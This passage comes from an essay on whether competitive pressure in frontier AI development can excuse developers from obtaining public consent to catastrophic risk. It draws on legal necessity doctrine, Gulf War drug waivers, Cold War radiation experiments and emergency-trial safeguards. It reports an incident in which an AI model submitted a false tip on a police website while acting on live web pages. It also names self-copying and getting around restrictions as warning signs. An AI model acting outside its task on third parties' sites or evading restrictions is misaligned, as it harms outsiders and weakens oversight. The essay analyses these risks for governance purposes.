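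A developer that helped to start the AI race is in a much weaker position. OpenAI's founders set up the company in 2015 partly because they feared Google would control advanced AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google hurried to release a competing chatbot. A party can contribute to an emergency without being its only cause, so it wouldn't be enough for OpenAI to say that somebody else would have started the race eventually. The Court didn't need to decide whether Czechoslovakia had contributed too before it ruled against Hungary. The warning in OpenAI's charter makes its position worse, because it shows the company had foreseen the danger. The charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it.

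A company that knowingly joins the AI race can't use the pressure from its competitors as an excuse, even if the race was already under way. Elon Musk, for example, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, then announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. But a small company far behind the leaders may add very little to the pressure, and in the commission's view a contribution must be substantial to defeat the plea.

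A latecomer that also claims to make everyone safer has a harder time using that excuse. It would have to be important enough to change how its rivals behave without making them hurry. A company could do this by publishing safety methods that its rivals copied while staying well behind them in capability. A company that releases models as good as the leaders' probably can't, and Amodei accepts that Anthropic's position at the front has sped up the field.

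Governments can help create a shortage of time by omission, as the Court's phrase about Hungary suggests. A government does this if it could limit its own companies, declines to, and then says the race leaves no time for consultation. This applies most clearly to the United States and China, and hardly at all to countries such as Kenya that have no frontier developers. The American government can point out that it doesn't control China, so its responsibility is only partial.

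Paragraph 1(b) of Article 25 also does not excuse an act that seriously impairs an essential interest of other states or of "the international community as a whole", and few interests are more essential than survival. A government could reply that its companies reduce the overall danger. It would then need evidence that other governments could examine, because under international law a state pleading necessity is not the only judge of whether it has met the conditions.

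### Having to treat an injury one has caused

Defenders of the developers can reply that blame for the past doesn't settle what anyone should do now. A surgeon who carelessly cuts an artery still has to stop the bleeding, and forbidding this because of the carelessness would be cruel to the patient. Similarly, if careful developers would now make a catastrophe less likely, ordering them to stop as a punishment could harm people who did nothing wrong.

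This is a good objection to a rule as strict as Article 25's. It also fits the Model Penal Code, which can excuse the later choice without excusing the carelessness that made it necessary. So a developer's part in starting the race doesn't prove that the developer should leave it. A developer that carelessly helped start the race might even have the same duty from now on as a careful one that joined later, if their participation would have the same effect.

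But a duty to treat the patient doesn't give the surgeon permission to treat without asking. The surgeon closes the artery without waiting for consent because the patient is unconscious and could bleed to death within minutes. Suppose instead that the surgeon realises the next day, when the patient is awake, that a swab is still inside them. The surgeon has to explain what happened and ask before operating again. The patient may well agree, but the mistake also gives them good reason to want a second opinion or a different surgeon.

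The AI case is closer to the swab than to the artery, as long as there are months in which to ask for consent. The developer might say that its competitors are worse. If so, it can tell people that, and they may choose to let it proceed. They would still need someone independent to check the claim, because the developer helped cause the problem and would profit from being chosen to fix it.

The surgeon's mistake is also over before the treatment begins, whereas a developer that joins the race to reduce its dangers may be adding to the competitive pressure as it works. Its duty to repair the damage therefore includes stopping whatever part of its work speeds up the race, unless it can show that stopping would leave people worse off.

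The Danube dispute included a version of the same argument. After Hungary withdrew, Czechoslovakia built its own dam at Čunovo and in October 1992 diverted 80 to 90 percent of the river's water into a canal. Slovakia, which took over the case when Czechoslovakia split up, argued that its predecessor had a duty to limit the damage from Hungary's broken promise. Hungary answered that such a duty affects how much compensation a wrongdoer owes, but can't excuse an unlawful act.

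The Court agreed with Hungary on this point. It ruled that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build the works but not to put them into operation. AI developers would have to ask people earlier, though they might prefer to follow the Court's distinction by building a powerful system and then waiting for permission to deploy it. Unlike an unused dam, which doesn't divert a river, an AI model can do harm before its release.

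## Earlier uses of urgency to set consent aside

In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Department of Defense began looking for a way to give soldiers unapproved drugs without their consent. The soldiers were healthy and able to decide for themselves, which makes this a closer precedent for the AI race than any trial on unconscious patients. American officials had earlier exposed people to danger without asking them, both at the first atomic test in 1945 and during the Cold War. In 2020, some researchers and philosophers argued that the usual research standards should be relaxed again because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

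### How consent became "not feasible" for soldiers

Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and the Department of Defense feared it would use them on American troops. The department wanted to give the troops a pill and a vaccine. The pill, pyridostigmine bromide, can make nerve-gas antidotes work better if soldiers take it before an attack, and doctors already prescribed it for the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The vaccine was for botulism, and laboratory workers had used it for years. The FDA had approved neither product for these uses. Nobody could ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas, so the evidence that the pill would work came from animals.

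The law already let doctors skip consent where it was "not feasible", but the FDA's rules limited this to patients who couldn't communicate or give valid consent, and whose representatives doctors couldn't reach in time. Enrique Mendez, the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, asked for a broader reading in a letter that the FDA reprinted in *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990). "But military combat is different," he wrote. He argued that a commander couldn't excuse soldiers from a mission because they had refused a drug, and that sending them into danger unprotected would be indefensible and might endanger the rest of their unit. He based his request on the military's inability to accept a refusal, without claiming that soldiers were unable to answer.

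The FDA agreed with him and issued an interim rule on December 21, 1990, which took effect the same day because fighting might start soon. The department had to request a waiver for each drug, show that no satisfactory alternative existed, and get a review board's approval. Each waiver lasted a year at most. The agency reasoned that soldiers might have to fight, so letting them decline the only available protection would be against their own interests, although they were in danger partly because the same government had sent them there.

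### Whether the military could have asked

The department was short of time. The FDA had granted waivers for both products by January 8, 1991, and the air war began about a week later. *The History of the Interim Rule*, part of a RAND study for the Pentagon, says this timing made orderly preparation "next to impossible". But the department had been discussing the waiver with the FDA since August, and could have spent some of those months explaining the drugs to the troops. A former Army officer later told the FDA that the military, perhaps the largest training organisation in the world, clearly had the resources to do so.

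The botulism vaccine provides the best evidence that consent was feasible. Commanders in the Gulf didn't have enough of it for everyone, so they made it voluntary even though they had a waiver of consent. Robert Belihar, the command surgeon, later testified that "we added the consent factor to it". They could have offered soldiers the same choice if the vaccine had been plentiful. The military later obtained consent from troops in Bosnia for a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, although that is a natural disease rather than a weapon.

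The military's reviewers hadn't all agreed that a waiver was necessary. The first review board to consider the botulism vaccine recommended asking for consent, according to FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999). A different military board then approved using the vaccine without consent. The FDA couldn't tell whether the second board had known of the first board's recommendation.

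In practice, troops often had no choice. *Is Military Research Hazardous to Veterans' Health* (1994), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, draws on interviews with 150 Gulf War veterans. Of the 17 who had received the botulism vaccine, 15 said they had been told they couldn't refuse, as did 54 of the 73 who had taken pyridostigmine. The numbers are small, and the veterans may not have been typical, but their answers about the vaccine contradict the official account that it was voluntary.

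### Doe v. Sullivan

A soldier stationed in Saudi Arabia, suing as John Doe, challenged the rule on January 11, 1991. A district court dismissed the case within three weeks. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the appeal in July, after the war had ended, in *John Doe v. Louis W. Sullivan* (1991).

Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for a majority of two, upheld the rule. She found "not feasible" ambiguous enough to include "impracticable", given the combat setting, the safety of other soldiers and the importance of the mission. Judge Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought the end of the war had also ended the dispute.

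The majority deferred to the FDA's reading of an unclear law. It also held that, in this war, the government's interests outweighed the soldiers' interest in refusing. But it didn't examine whether officers could have asked their troops for consent. The judgment therefore shows that the waiver was legal, but not that it was necessary.

The judges did notice that soldiers might have no chance to challenge such a waiver in court before they received the drug, because the department didn't have to publish its requests and the FDA didn't have to publish its decisions.

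### What went wrong with pyridostigmine

The FDA had granted the waivers largely because the department promised to inform the troops. The agency later concluded that the department had not distributed the information sheet on pyridostigmine as required, put the agreed label on the pills, or reported side effects promptly. Medics also failed to enter the botulism vaccine in soldiers' permanent immunisation records. Wolfe's *Statement on Petition to Repeal DOD/FDA Regulation* accused the department of having "flagrantly violated" its agreements with the FDA.

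These failures undermined the waiver's purpose, which was to protect everyone in the unit. The FDA found that poor information led some soldiers to take the wrong number of pills or ignore the order to take them. In the Senate interviews, 14 of the 73 veterans who had taken pyridostigmine said they had skipped some pills because they feared the drug was causing their symptoms. Soldiers might have been more willing to take the drug if they had been told honestly about its side effects.

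The Senate staff also doubted that either product would have worked:

- **The pill.** Pyridostigmine was meant for the nerve agent soman. In rodents, taking it beforehand made the antidotes less effective against sarin, which Iraq also had.
- **The vaccine.** A full course required three injections over 12 weeks. Most of the roughly 8,000 recipients had their first injection no earlier than January 23, a week into the air war, and the fighting ended before the third was due.

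Officials had argued that pyridostigmine was safe because soldiers took much smaller doses than patients with myasthenia gravis. The staff answered that a diabetic may need a dose of insulin that could kill a healthy person. In one corps, about half of the 41,650 soldiers who took the pill reported side effects. Most found them tolerable, but soldiers made 483 visits to clinics or aid stations.

It is unclear how many people took the drug. The RAND history puts the number at over 250,000, while the Senate staff repeated an official estimate of about two thirds of the nearly 700,000 troops. The poor records also made it harder to find out whether the pill caused the chronic illnesses that many veterans developed. A 1999 scientific review by RAND concluded that the possibility could not be dismissed. *White House Sets Rules for Use of Investigational Drugs* (1999) reported that defense leaders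 nevertheless stood by the decision to issue the drug. In 2008 a federal advisory committee blamed pyridostigmine and pesticides for the illnesses, but in 2010 the Institute of Medicine found the evidence too weak to blame any particular drug or toxin.

Some reviewers condemned the original decision, but a presidential committee found in 1996 that the two agencies had "deliberated carefully" and had been responding to a real threat. It criticised the records, and the FDA for leaving the interim rule in place for five years without improving it. When the FDA finally asked for comments in 1997, 119 of the 134 it received were in favour of revoking the rule. Two supported keeping it, including one from the Department of Defense.

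### Why only the President can now waive consent

In 1998 Congress took the decision to waive consent away from the FDA. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, only the President may waive a soldier's consent to an investigational drug, and must do so in a written determination. If the President grants a waiver, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees in Congress. Soldiers must receive written notice, including the possible side effects, before they take the drug. The FDA had issued its interim rule for a war that lasted six weeks, and the rule stayed in force for nearly nine years, until the FDA revoked it in October 1999.

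The 1998 law let the President waive consent if obtaining it was not feasible, was against the soldier's best interests, or was against the interests of national security. In 2004 Congress kept only the national security ground. The amended law is more honest, since a President can no longer claim that soldiers who are able to decide can't be asked. But it is also looser, because the amendment removed the President's statutory duty to apply the FDA's criteria.

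In *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2003), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped compulsory anthrax vaccination in the military because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax and the President, who alone could waive the consent requirement, had not done so. The military could still offer the vaccine to service members who consented.

### The Cold War radiation experiments

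The radiation experiments whose disclosure helped to end deferred consent in 1993 had begun during the Second World War. In 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate those conducted between 1944 and 1974. The government had wanted to know how radiation affected people so that it could protect weapons workers, treat casualties and prepare for a nuclear war with the Soviet Union.

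Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to measure how quickly the body got rid of it. The results could help set safety limits for people who made bombs, but they offered the patients nothing. Most of the patients could have given or refused consent if someone had asked. Plutonium was secret at first, but a doctor could have asked for permission without naming it, by saying that the injection was radioactive and wouldn't help the patient.

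The committee reached a similar conclusion about the experiments most closely connected with national security. According to AIP, it wrote in its 1995 report that national security considerations would not "have barred satisfying the basic elements of voluntary consent". It also found no official policy from the period that made an exception to consent for national security. A 1953 Pentagon memorandum required written consent from volunteers in atomic, biological and chemical research, but it was classified top secret, so many of the people it was meant to protect could not have known about it.

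Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* finds that the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb programme in 1947, hid the plutonium injections for reasons "not directly related to national security". In a memorandum that year, the commission ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

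Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive material as tracers and probably did no physical harm. The committee thought the "legacy of distrust" was probably worse. Clinton apologised for the experiments when its report came out, according to Physics Today's *Clinton Apologizes for Cold War's Radiation Experiments*.

Officials justified some Cold War programmes more directly by what a rival might be doing. Under MKULTRA, the CIA tested LSD and other drugs on people who didn't know they were taking part, because it feared that the Soviet Union and China had learned to control behaviour. Sidney Gottlieb, who had run the programme, told senators in 1977 that the risk was reasonable "in an issue where national survival might be concerned". Telling people would have spoiled some of the experiments, since the CIA wanted to know what the drugs did to someone who didn't expect them.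 Those experiments would have met one condition of the later rule for emergency research, that the study be impracticable with consent, but they would have failed nearly all the others.

The government also exposed whole communities. In December 1949 the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in an operation called the Green Run. Officials wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production from a distance. That aim was a better reason for secrecy than fear of lawsuits, because an announcement could have helped the Soviet Union hide its plants. But the people downwind gained nothing directly from the test, and they had no way to refuse.

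### The Trinity test and the atmosphere

The first atomic test, on July 16, 1945, is the only one of these cases in which scientists had considered whether they might kill everyone on Earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere.

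Teller's colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that the air would lose energy too quickly for this to happen, mainly by radiating it away. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller analysis in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

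Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote in his 1956 memoir that he and Robert Oppenheimer had agreed to stop unless the calculations could rule out the danger, since it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A 1959 interview gave Compton's limit as a chance of about three in a million. Bethe objected that there had never been any such chance, and the number may be a garbled memory. Even so, in Compton's account, he did not treat the prospect of a German bomb as a reason to accept whatever risk the American one carried.

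The race with Germany was also over by then. Allied investigators had learned by the end of 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because his reason for joining it had gone. The others continued working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the test.

They had another reason to continue, because the war with Japan was still killing huge numbers of people and a bomb might end it. That could justify urgency, but it wasn't a race, since Japan wasn't close to building a bomb either. President Truman also wanted a test result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which opened the day after the test.

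Officials couldn't have asked the world's population for consent to the Trinity test without revealing the weapon to Japan. But they could have done much more for the ranching families nearby, who received no warning. The Army told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. A 2010 study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that radiation levels in some public areas after the test were about 10,000 times what the rules now allow. Congress didn't extend compensation to people in New Mexico exposed to the fallout until 2025.

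The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but a later test showed that such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about six megatons and got fifteen, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

### Research standards in the pandemic

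During the COVID-19 pandemic, people argued for loosening research rules. Their reasoning was roughly that a treatment or vaccine would be enormously valuable, that the usual rules slowed the search for one, and that people died with each week of delay. Many countries sped up ethics reviews without changing what the reviewers required. Some philosophers went further and proposed riskier studies, and a few suggested conscripting people into vaccine trials.

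Most people in COVID-19 trials could give consent, and the most prominent proposal for riskier research, human challenge trials, relied on it. In these trials, researchers would deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test vaccines faster. Richard Chappell and Peter Singer defended such research in 2020 for "fully informed volunteers". They argued that if society lets nurses take a certain risk of infection, it should let volunteers take a similar risk for promising research. Their argument supports letting people accept more risk, but it doesn't support imposing risk on people who haven't agreed.

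The main dispute was over the quality of the evidence. In *Against Pandemic Research Exceptionalism* (2020), the ethicists Alex London and Jonathan Kimmelman rejected the idea that flawed evidence now is better than good evidence later. They argued that a crisis makes reliable answers more valuable, because doctors and governments will act on them at once and on a huge scale. Small, badly designed studies also compete with better ones for patients and staff. By early April 2020, researchers in North America had registered 18 trials of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, with plans to enrol more than 75,000 people in total.

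The results largely supported them. Two FDA officials, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, examined nearly 2,900 arms of COVID-19 treatment trials (an arm is a group of patients who receive the same treatment). In 2021, they found that only about 5% belonged to trials that were randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer. The FDA itself had authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine on thin evidence in March 2020, and withdrew the authorisation in June.

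RECOVERY, a large British trial, showed that researchers could be both fast and careful. It enrolled its first patient nine days after the investigators drafted the protocol, using short consent forms and collecting little data beyond the essentials. Patients gave consent, or a representative did if the patient was too ill. By June 2020 the trial had found that hydroxychloroquine didn't reduce deaths in hospital and that the cheap steroid dexamethasone did. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those who received dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those who received usual care.

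Supporters of exceptional measures can fairly reply that the ordinary process was too slow in places. Britain's COVID-19 human challenge study began only in March 2021, after the first vaccines were in use, so nobody knows how much time an earlier study might have saved. But delays in approving research on volunteers are a reason to approve it faster while still requiring consent.

### What carries over to AI

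The Gulf War case is the closest parallel to the AI race, because the people exposed could have given or refused consent, and officials cited an enemy's weapons as the reason for not asking. Like some AI developers, the military also claimed to be protecting people from a danger that somebody else would create. But the military had a stronger case than the developers. Soldiers had enlisted and were under military command, whereas the public has never agreed to take orders from an AI company. The pill was also meant to protect the person taking it, and it didn't expose anyone outside the war zone.

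The 2004 law suggests how a government could honestly grant similar authority to an AI developer. An elected leader would state in writing that national security outweighs people's right to refuse, so voters would at least know who was responsible.

Trinity resembles AI in the scale of the possible harm, but Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent risk is more than 30,000 times the limit attributed to Compton. The physicists were also worried about one specific reaction and could compare the energy it would release with the energy the air would lose, while nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

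Defenders of the AI race could cite the Trinity test in their support, since the atmosphere didn't ignite and a German bomb would have been a disaster. The test does show that people may reasonably run a tiny risk of extinction to avoid a terrible alternative. But it also shows how easily a project can continue after the rival that justified it is gone.

The radiation experiments show the dangers of secrecy more than the dangers of a race. Fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations can lead AI companies to keep secrets, and outsiders can't easily tell those motives from a real need to hide technical details.

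The pandemic differs from the AI race because the virus spread whether or not anyone studied it, whereas faster AI development brings the danger closer. London and Kimmelman's point that urgency makes good evidence more important still applies to AI, since a hurried mistake about a frontier model could affect everyone.

People learned of most of these abuses years later, when veterans testified, officials opened their files and Congress changed the law. Those remedies came late and were often inadequate, and even they required survivors. After an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody could hold a hearing or pay compensation, so any review of the decision to proceed would have to happen before people were exposed to the risk.

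## What would have to stand in for consent

Suppose a developer could show that the public was unable to consent, that no satisfactory alternative existed, that people stood to benefit directly and that time was short. Medical investigators in that position would still have to consult the community, disclose the research publicly, arrange independent monitoring, give relatives a chance to object, notify each patient early and let patients leave.

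These measures give people some chance to refuse and give outsiders some power over the study, but they don't amount to consent. Researchers have examined how well they work in practice, with mixed results.

### What happened in the trials

In *A Systematic Review Of The Food And Drug Administration's 'Exception From Informed Consent' Pathway*, Feldman, Hey and Kesselheim (2018) reviewed the FDA's files and found 41 trials with 46,964 patients. Investigators had enrolled 96% of the patients without consent, so they rarely got a representative's signature in time, despite their duty to look for one.

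Twenty-four of the trials set out to show that a new treatment was better than the existing one, and two succeeded. Many of the treatments had adverse effects, including deaths, brain damage and heart attacks. Before each trial, a review board had to find that the evidence supported a hope of benefit. A trial that finds no benefit can still be worth running, because it stops doctors from adopting a useless drug. But two successes in 24 is still a poor record for predictions based on evidence, and AI developers have much weaker evidence that people will benefit from their work.

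Independent monitoring seems to limit the damage more than any other safeguard. *A Census of Clinical Trials* (Snyder and Merz, 2022) identified 105 trials that investigators had run or planned under the exception. Of the 68 full-scale trials that had ended, 30 (44%) had stopped early, 17 of them because the treatment wasn't working or wasn't safe. Only one stopped because the treatment was clearly better. In most other fields, 11% to 20% of trials stop early, but one review of stroke trials found 41%, so the rate may be high simply because emergencies are hard to treat.

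The trial of progesterone for head injuries stopped 258 patients short of its target because safety monitors concluded that continuing would be futile, according to Trauma News' *Trial halted* (2014). A monitoring committee can only recommend stopping, but the FDA can order a trial to halt and a review board can withdraw its approval.

Public disclosure works less well. Snyder and Merz had to search several databases and email 99 researchers to find all the trials, and about a third of the researchers didn't reply. They call this "somewhat ironic", since the rule requires investigators to tell the public about their studies.

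### Who hears about a trial beforehand

In their 2019 review of consultation surveys, Feldman and colleagues found that the people investigators surveyed often differed demographically from the study patients. African Americans made up 29.3% of the patients whose race was recorded at American sites, more than twice their share of the population, but only 16.7% of the Americans surveyed. Men were 65.6% of the patients and 42.9% of the people surveyed. According to *Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research*, one reason for the racial imbalance among patients is that serious injuries are more common in poorer areas, where more people from minorities live.

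The effort also varied, from six surveys submitted to the FDA in one trial to 7,453 in another. The FDA has never said how much approval is enough, or what a review board should do when many people object. It also doesn't require investigators to record whether they changed anything in response. Investigators can therefore complete a consultation without anyone being able to say what result would have stopped the trial. Feldman and colleagues want the FDA to fix most of these problems.

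Consultation also takes time. The lead hospital for a recent trial of two sedatives spent a year on consultation and publicity, as *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes.

Even so, hardly any of the eventual patients hear about a trial, which may be why so few people opted out of RAMPART. *ED patients unsure about waiving consent* (2007) reports that about 8% of nearly 500 emergency patients surveyed had heard of the PolyHeme trial, even after widespread press coverage. One of the researchers, Wayne Triner, asked how people were supposed to opt out of a study they didn't know existed. But he also thought a register of willing participants would be useless, because almost nobody would sign up.

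After PAMPer, the trial of plasma in medical helicopters, researchers interviewed 93 patients and relatives in Pittsburgh. None remembered hearing about the study beforehand or knowing that they could opt out, according to *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*. Of those interviewed, 8.6% said they would have opted out if they had known. If they were typical, about 15 of the 169 patients enrolled in Pittsburgh would have opted out. A lack of objections is therefore weak evidence that people accept a risk, in medicine or in AI.

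### What patients think afterwards

Most patients approve when they learn they were enrolled without consent. Neal Dickert, a cardiologist and ethicist at Emory University, and his colleagues interviewed 61 RAMPART patients or relatives. Of those who answered, 82% were glad that they or their family member had taken part and 73% found it acceptable that nobody had asked first, while 17% found it unacceptable. Many had trouble understanding the trial. In the progesterone trial, Dickert's team interviewed 85 people, of whom 78% accepted their own enrolment without consent. Black interviewees were less accepting than white interviewees (55% against 83%), though only 11 Black people were interviewed.

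A larger survey, *Patient and Surrogate Postenrollment Perspectives on Research* (2020), found more opposition among 317 patients and relatives from another seizure trial. Only 10% disagreed that they were glad to have been included, but 27% disagreed with enrolment without prior consent. That figure was 36% among Black participants and 23% among white participants. People can evidently be glad they had a treatment and still object to how the decision was made. AI developers who expect the public to thank them later could face the same objection.

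The result of a trial also affects whether people accept having been enrolled in it. In the PAMPer interviews, 88.2% accepted their enrolment without consent before they heard the outcome. That rose to 94.6% after the interviewer told them that plasma had reduced deaths, and fell to 79.6% when the interviewer asked them to imagine that it had made no difference or done harm. The people who fared worst are the hardest to interview. Forty-one of the Pittsburgh patients had died, and only nine of their relatives took part.

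Investigators usually manage to tell patients afterwards that they were enrolled. In the small trial described in *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent*, they reached 47 of 50 patients or their representatives, after an average of 6.55 days and at most 51. They waited until someone was able to understand the news. But many patients don't remember it later. In the PAMPer interviews, typically held more than three years after enrolment, nearly half of the people didn't recall being enrolled. In *Perspectives of ICU Patients on Deferred Consent*, 59% of former intensive-care patients didn't know they had been in a study.

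### The nearest arrangements in AI

AI developers already take some of the same precautions, and three American states now require some of them by law. The table lists each medical safeguard with its closest AI counterpart.

| Medical safeguard | Nearest AI arrangement | Independent? | Binding? | Before exposure? | Able to stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a review board | Review by outside evaluators | Partly | No | Sometimes | No |
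| Community consultation | Occasional public-input exercises | Partly | No | Sometimes | No |
| Disclosure before and after | Risk reports, and transparency reports under state law | No | State reports only | By release, but after training | No |
| Data monitoring committee | Annual audit in Illinois | Yes, though the developer pays | From 2028 | Mostly not | No |
| Notice to each subject | Incident reports to state officials | No | Yes, under state law | No | No |
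| Relatives' objection and the right to leave | None | – | – | – | – |

Risk reports are the closest thing to disclosure. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that the company's models of that summer posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. It didn't cover deliberate misuse. The nonprofit METR reviewed the argument, but the models were already in public use. The report could help people check Anthropic's reasoning, but it couldn't help them decide whether to accept the risk.

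The best example of consultation is probably a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. The participants could influence how the chatbot behaved, but nobody asked them whether the company should build more powerful systems.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, to report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar but set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and both take effect at the start of 2027. All three also require developers to send officials their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). So officials may learn of some dangers that the public doesn't.

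Only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result and neither can have any other financial interest in the other, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These auditors would be about as independent as the review boards in much of medical research, where hospitals run their own boards and companies pay commercial ones.

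But the auditor's task is much narrower than a review board's. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly requires it to write a safety framework and follow it. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully. The auditor can recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). However, an unfavorable audit doesn't take a model out of use.

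None of the three laws creates a body whose approval a company needs before it trains or releases a model. People exposed to the risk can't enforce the laws themselves. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and in California only the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

### A false tip to the police

An incident in 2026 shows how far AI is from meeting the medical duty to tell people promptly. On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, suggesting that it might have information about one of the cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them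 on October 7. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The tip did little harm, and Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it, since the police might never have found out otherwise. The company also notified the other government agencies affected by similar incidents and published a report. But the police waited 81 days to be told, a month longer than the longest delay in the small trial above. The trial's investigators had to wait for injured people to recover or for families to understand what had happened, but a police department can read an email the day it arrives.

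Anthropic may not have noticed the tip for part of the 81 days. That would explain the delay, but it would also mean the company let a model act on other people's websites without promptly checking what it did there. A clinical investigator who didn't know which patients had received a drug would be in serious trouble with the review board.

The new state laws probably wouldn't have helped. They concern critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and a spam message to the police is unlikely to count. The reports also go to state officials, whereas in medicine the duty is to tell the patient, or the family if the patient has died. If detectives had acted on the false tip, the equivalent people to tell would have included the victim's relatives and anyone the police questioned.

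### What a faithful equivalent would need

An AI version of these safeguards would have to begin before training, not just before release. An independent board would need the power to refuse a project, and the developer shouldn't be able to choose the board's members or look for another board more likely to approve. A duty to report refusals, like the one in the medical rule, would stop an AI company from quietly replacing an evaluator who disagreed with it.

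Consultation would need a question that people could answer, such as whether a company may, under a given set of precautions, train a system that can do most AI research. The organisers should say beforehand what level of opposition would stop or change the project, and afterwards publish what they changed. They should sample people in proportion to what they stand to lose. For a worldwide risk, that means most participants would live outside the United States. Randomly chosen panels in several dozen countries could complete the consultation in a few months. A company could consult each year on the most dangerous work it was planning, since consulting on every new model would be impractical at the present pace.

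The monitoring committee is a harder problem because, unlike the monitors of a drug trial, monitors of an extinction risk can't wait for even one instance of the outcome they are trying to prevent. They would have to rely on warning signs, which the company and the committee could agree on before training begins. Examples include a model that copies itself without permission, or one that repeatedly gets around restrictions. Anthropic said that most of the incidents it disclosed with the Philadelphia tip were of the second kind.

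A committee that could read Anthropic's logs might have noticed the false tip in July. It could then have asked the company to cut the model's access to live websites until somebody understood why it had happened. A recommendation wouldn't be enough for a more serious warning sign, because a company in a race has strong reasons to explain away bad results. A regulator would need the power to enforce a stop, as the FDA can with a drug trial.

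Developers who object that all this would take longer than the race allows could do the work in advance, as the RAMPART investigators did, by setting up the board, the panels and the stopping rules before they have a system that needs them. If rivals refuse to accept such safeguards, that may affect whether a developer can practically adopt them, but the arrangements that remain still wouldn't be equivalent to the medical ones.

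### When nobody can leave

The largest difference between the two cases is that a patient who wakes up in a trial can leave it, while nobody can opt out of living in a world where a company is building superintelligence.

A defender of the developers could say that the right to leave makes little difference in medicine. Feldman, Hey and Kesselheim found that fewer than 1% of patients withdrew before the main result. In RAMPART, investigators recorded that result when the ambulance reached the hospital, after the patient had received the injection. Withdrawing couldn't undo the injection, so the right to withdraw mainly let people refuse follow-up and further use of their data.

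This is true of a single injection, but AI development is more like a course of treatment in which the dose keeps rising. Each more capable model adds to the exposure, so a right to stop would matter more than it did in RAMPART. Even if only 1% of the world's population wanted to leave, that would be about 80 million people.

Medical trials that assign whole villages or hospital wards to a treatment can also be hard to leave. If a health department sprays a village against mosquitoes, a villager can't easily avoid taking part. The Ottawa Statement, a set of ethical guidelines for such trials published in 2012, lets a committee waive consent only if the study would otherwise be infeasible and poses no more than minimal risk. A village leader can permit the trial but can't consent for the villagers. By that standard, the risk must be smaller when people can't easily leave, but AI developers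 are asking to impose greater risks on people who can't easily leave.

The developers could reply that they add only a minimal risk to the one their rivals create. Emergency researchers face a similar problem, because it is unclear what "minimal risk" means for patients who are already likely to die. But a trial that compares two standard drugs gives patients what they might have received anyway, and a doctor can check the record of what those drugs do, while a new AI system has no such record.

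People who can't leave a project could still be given a regular chance to withdraw together if they change their minds. A government could approve the project for one year at a time, so that it would lapse unless the government renewed it. People would then not need to win a repeal to withdraw.

Smaller steps would make that opportunity more valuable. Suppose a project carries a 10% total risk of catastrophe, divided equally among five steps. Each step then carries a risk of about 2.1%, because 0.979⁵ is roughly 0.9. If the public withdraws after two steps, it has borne a risk of about 4% instead of 10%. Most of the risk may instead come from the last and most capable system, which would make stopping before that step more valuable. It could also come from a single step that nobody recognises as dangerous, in which case the yearly vote would offer little protection.

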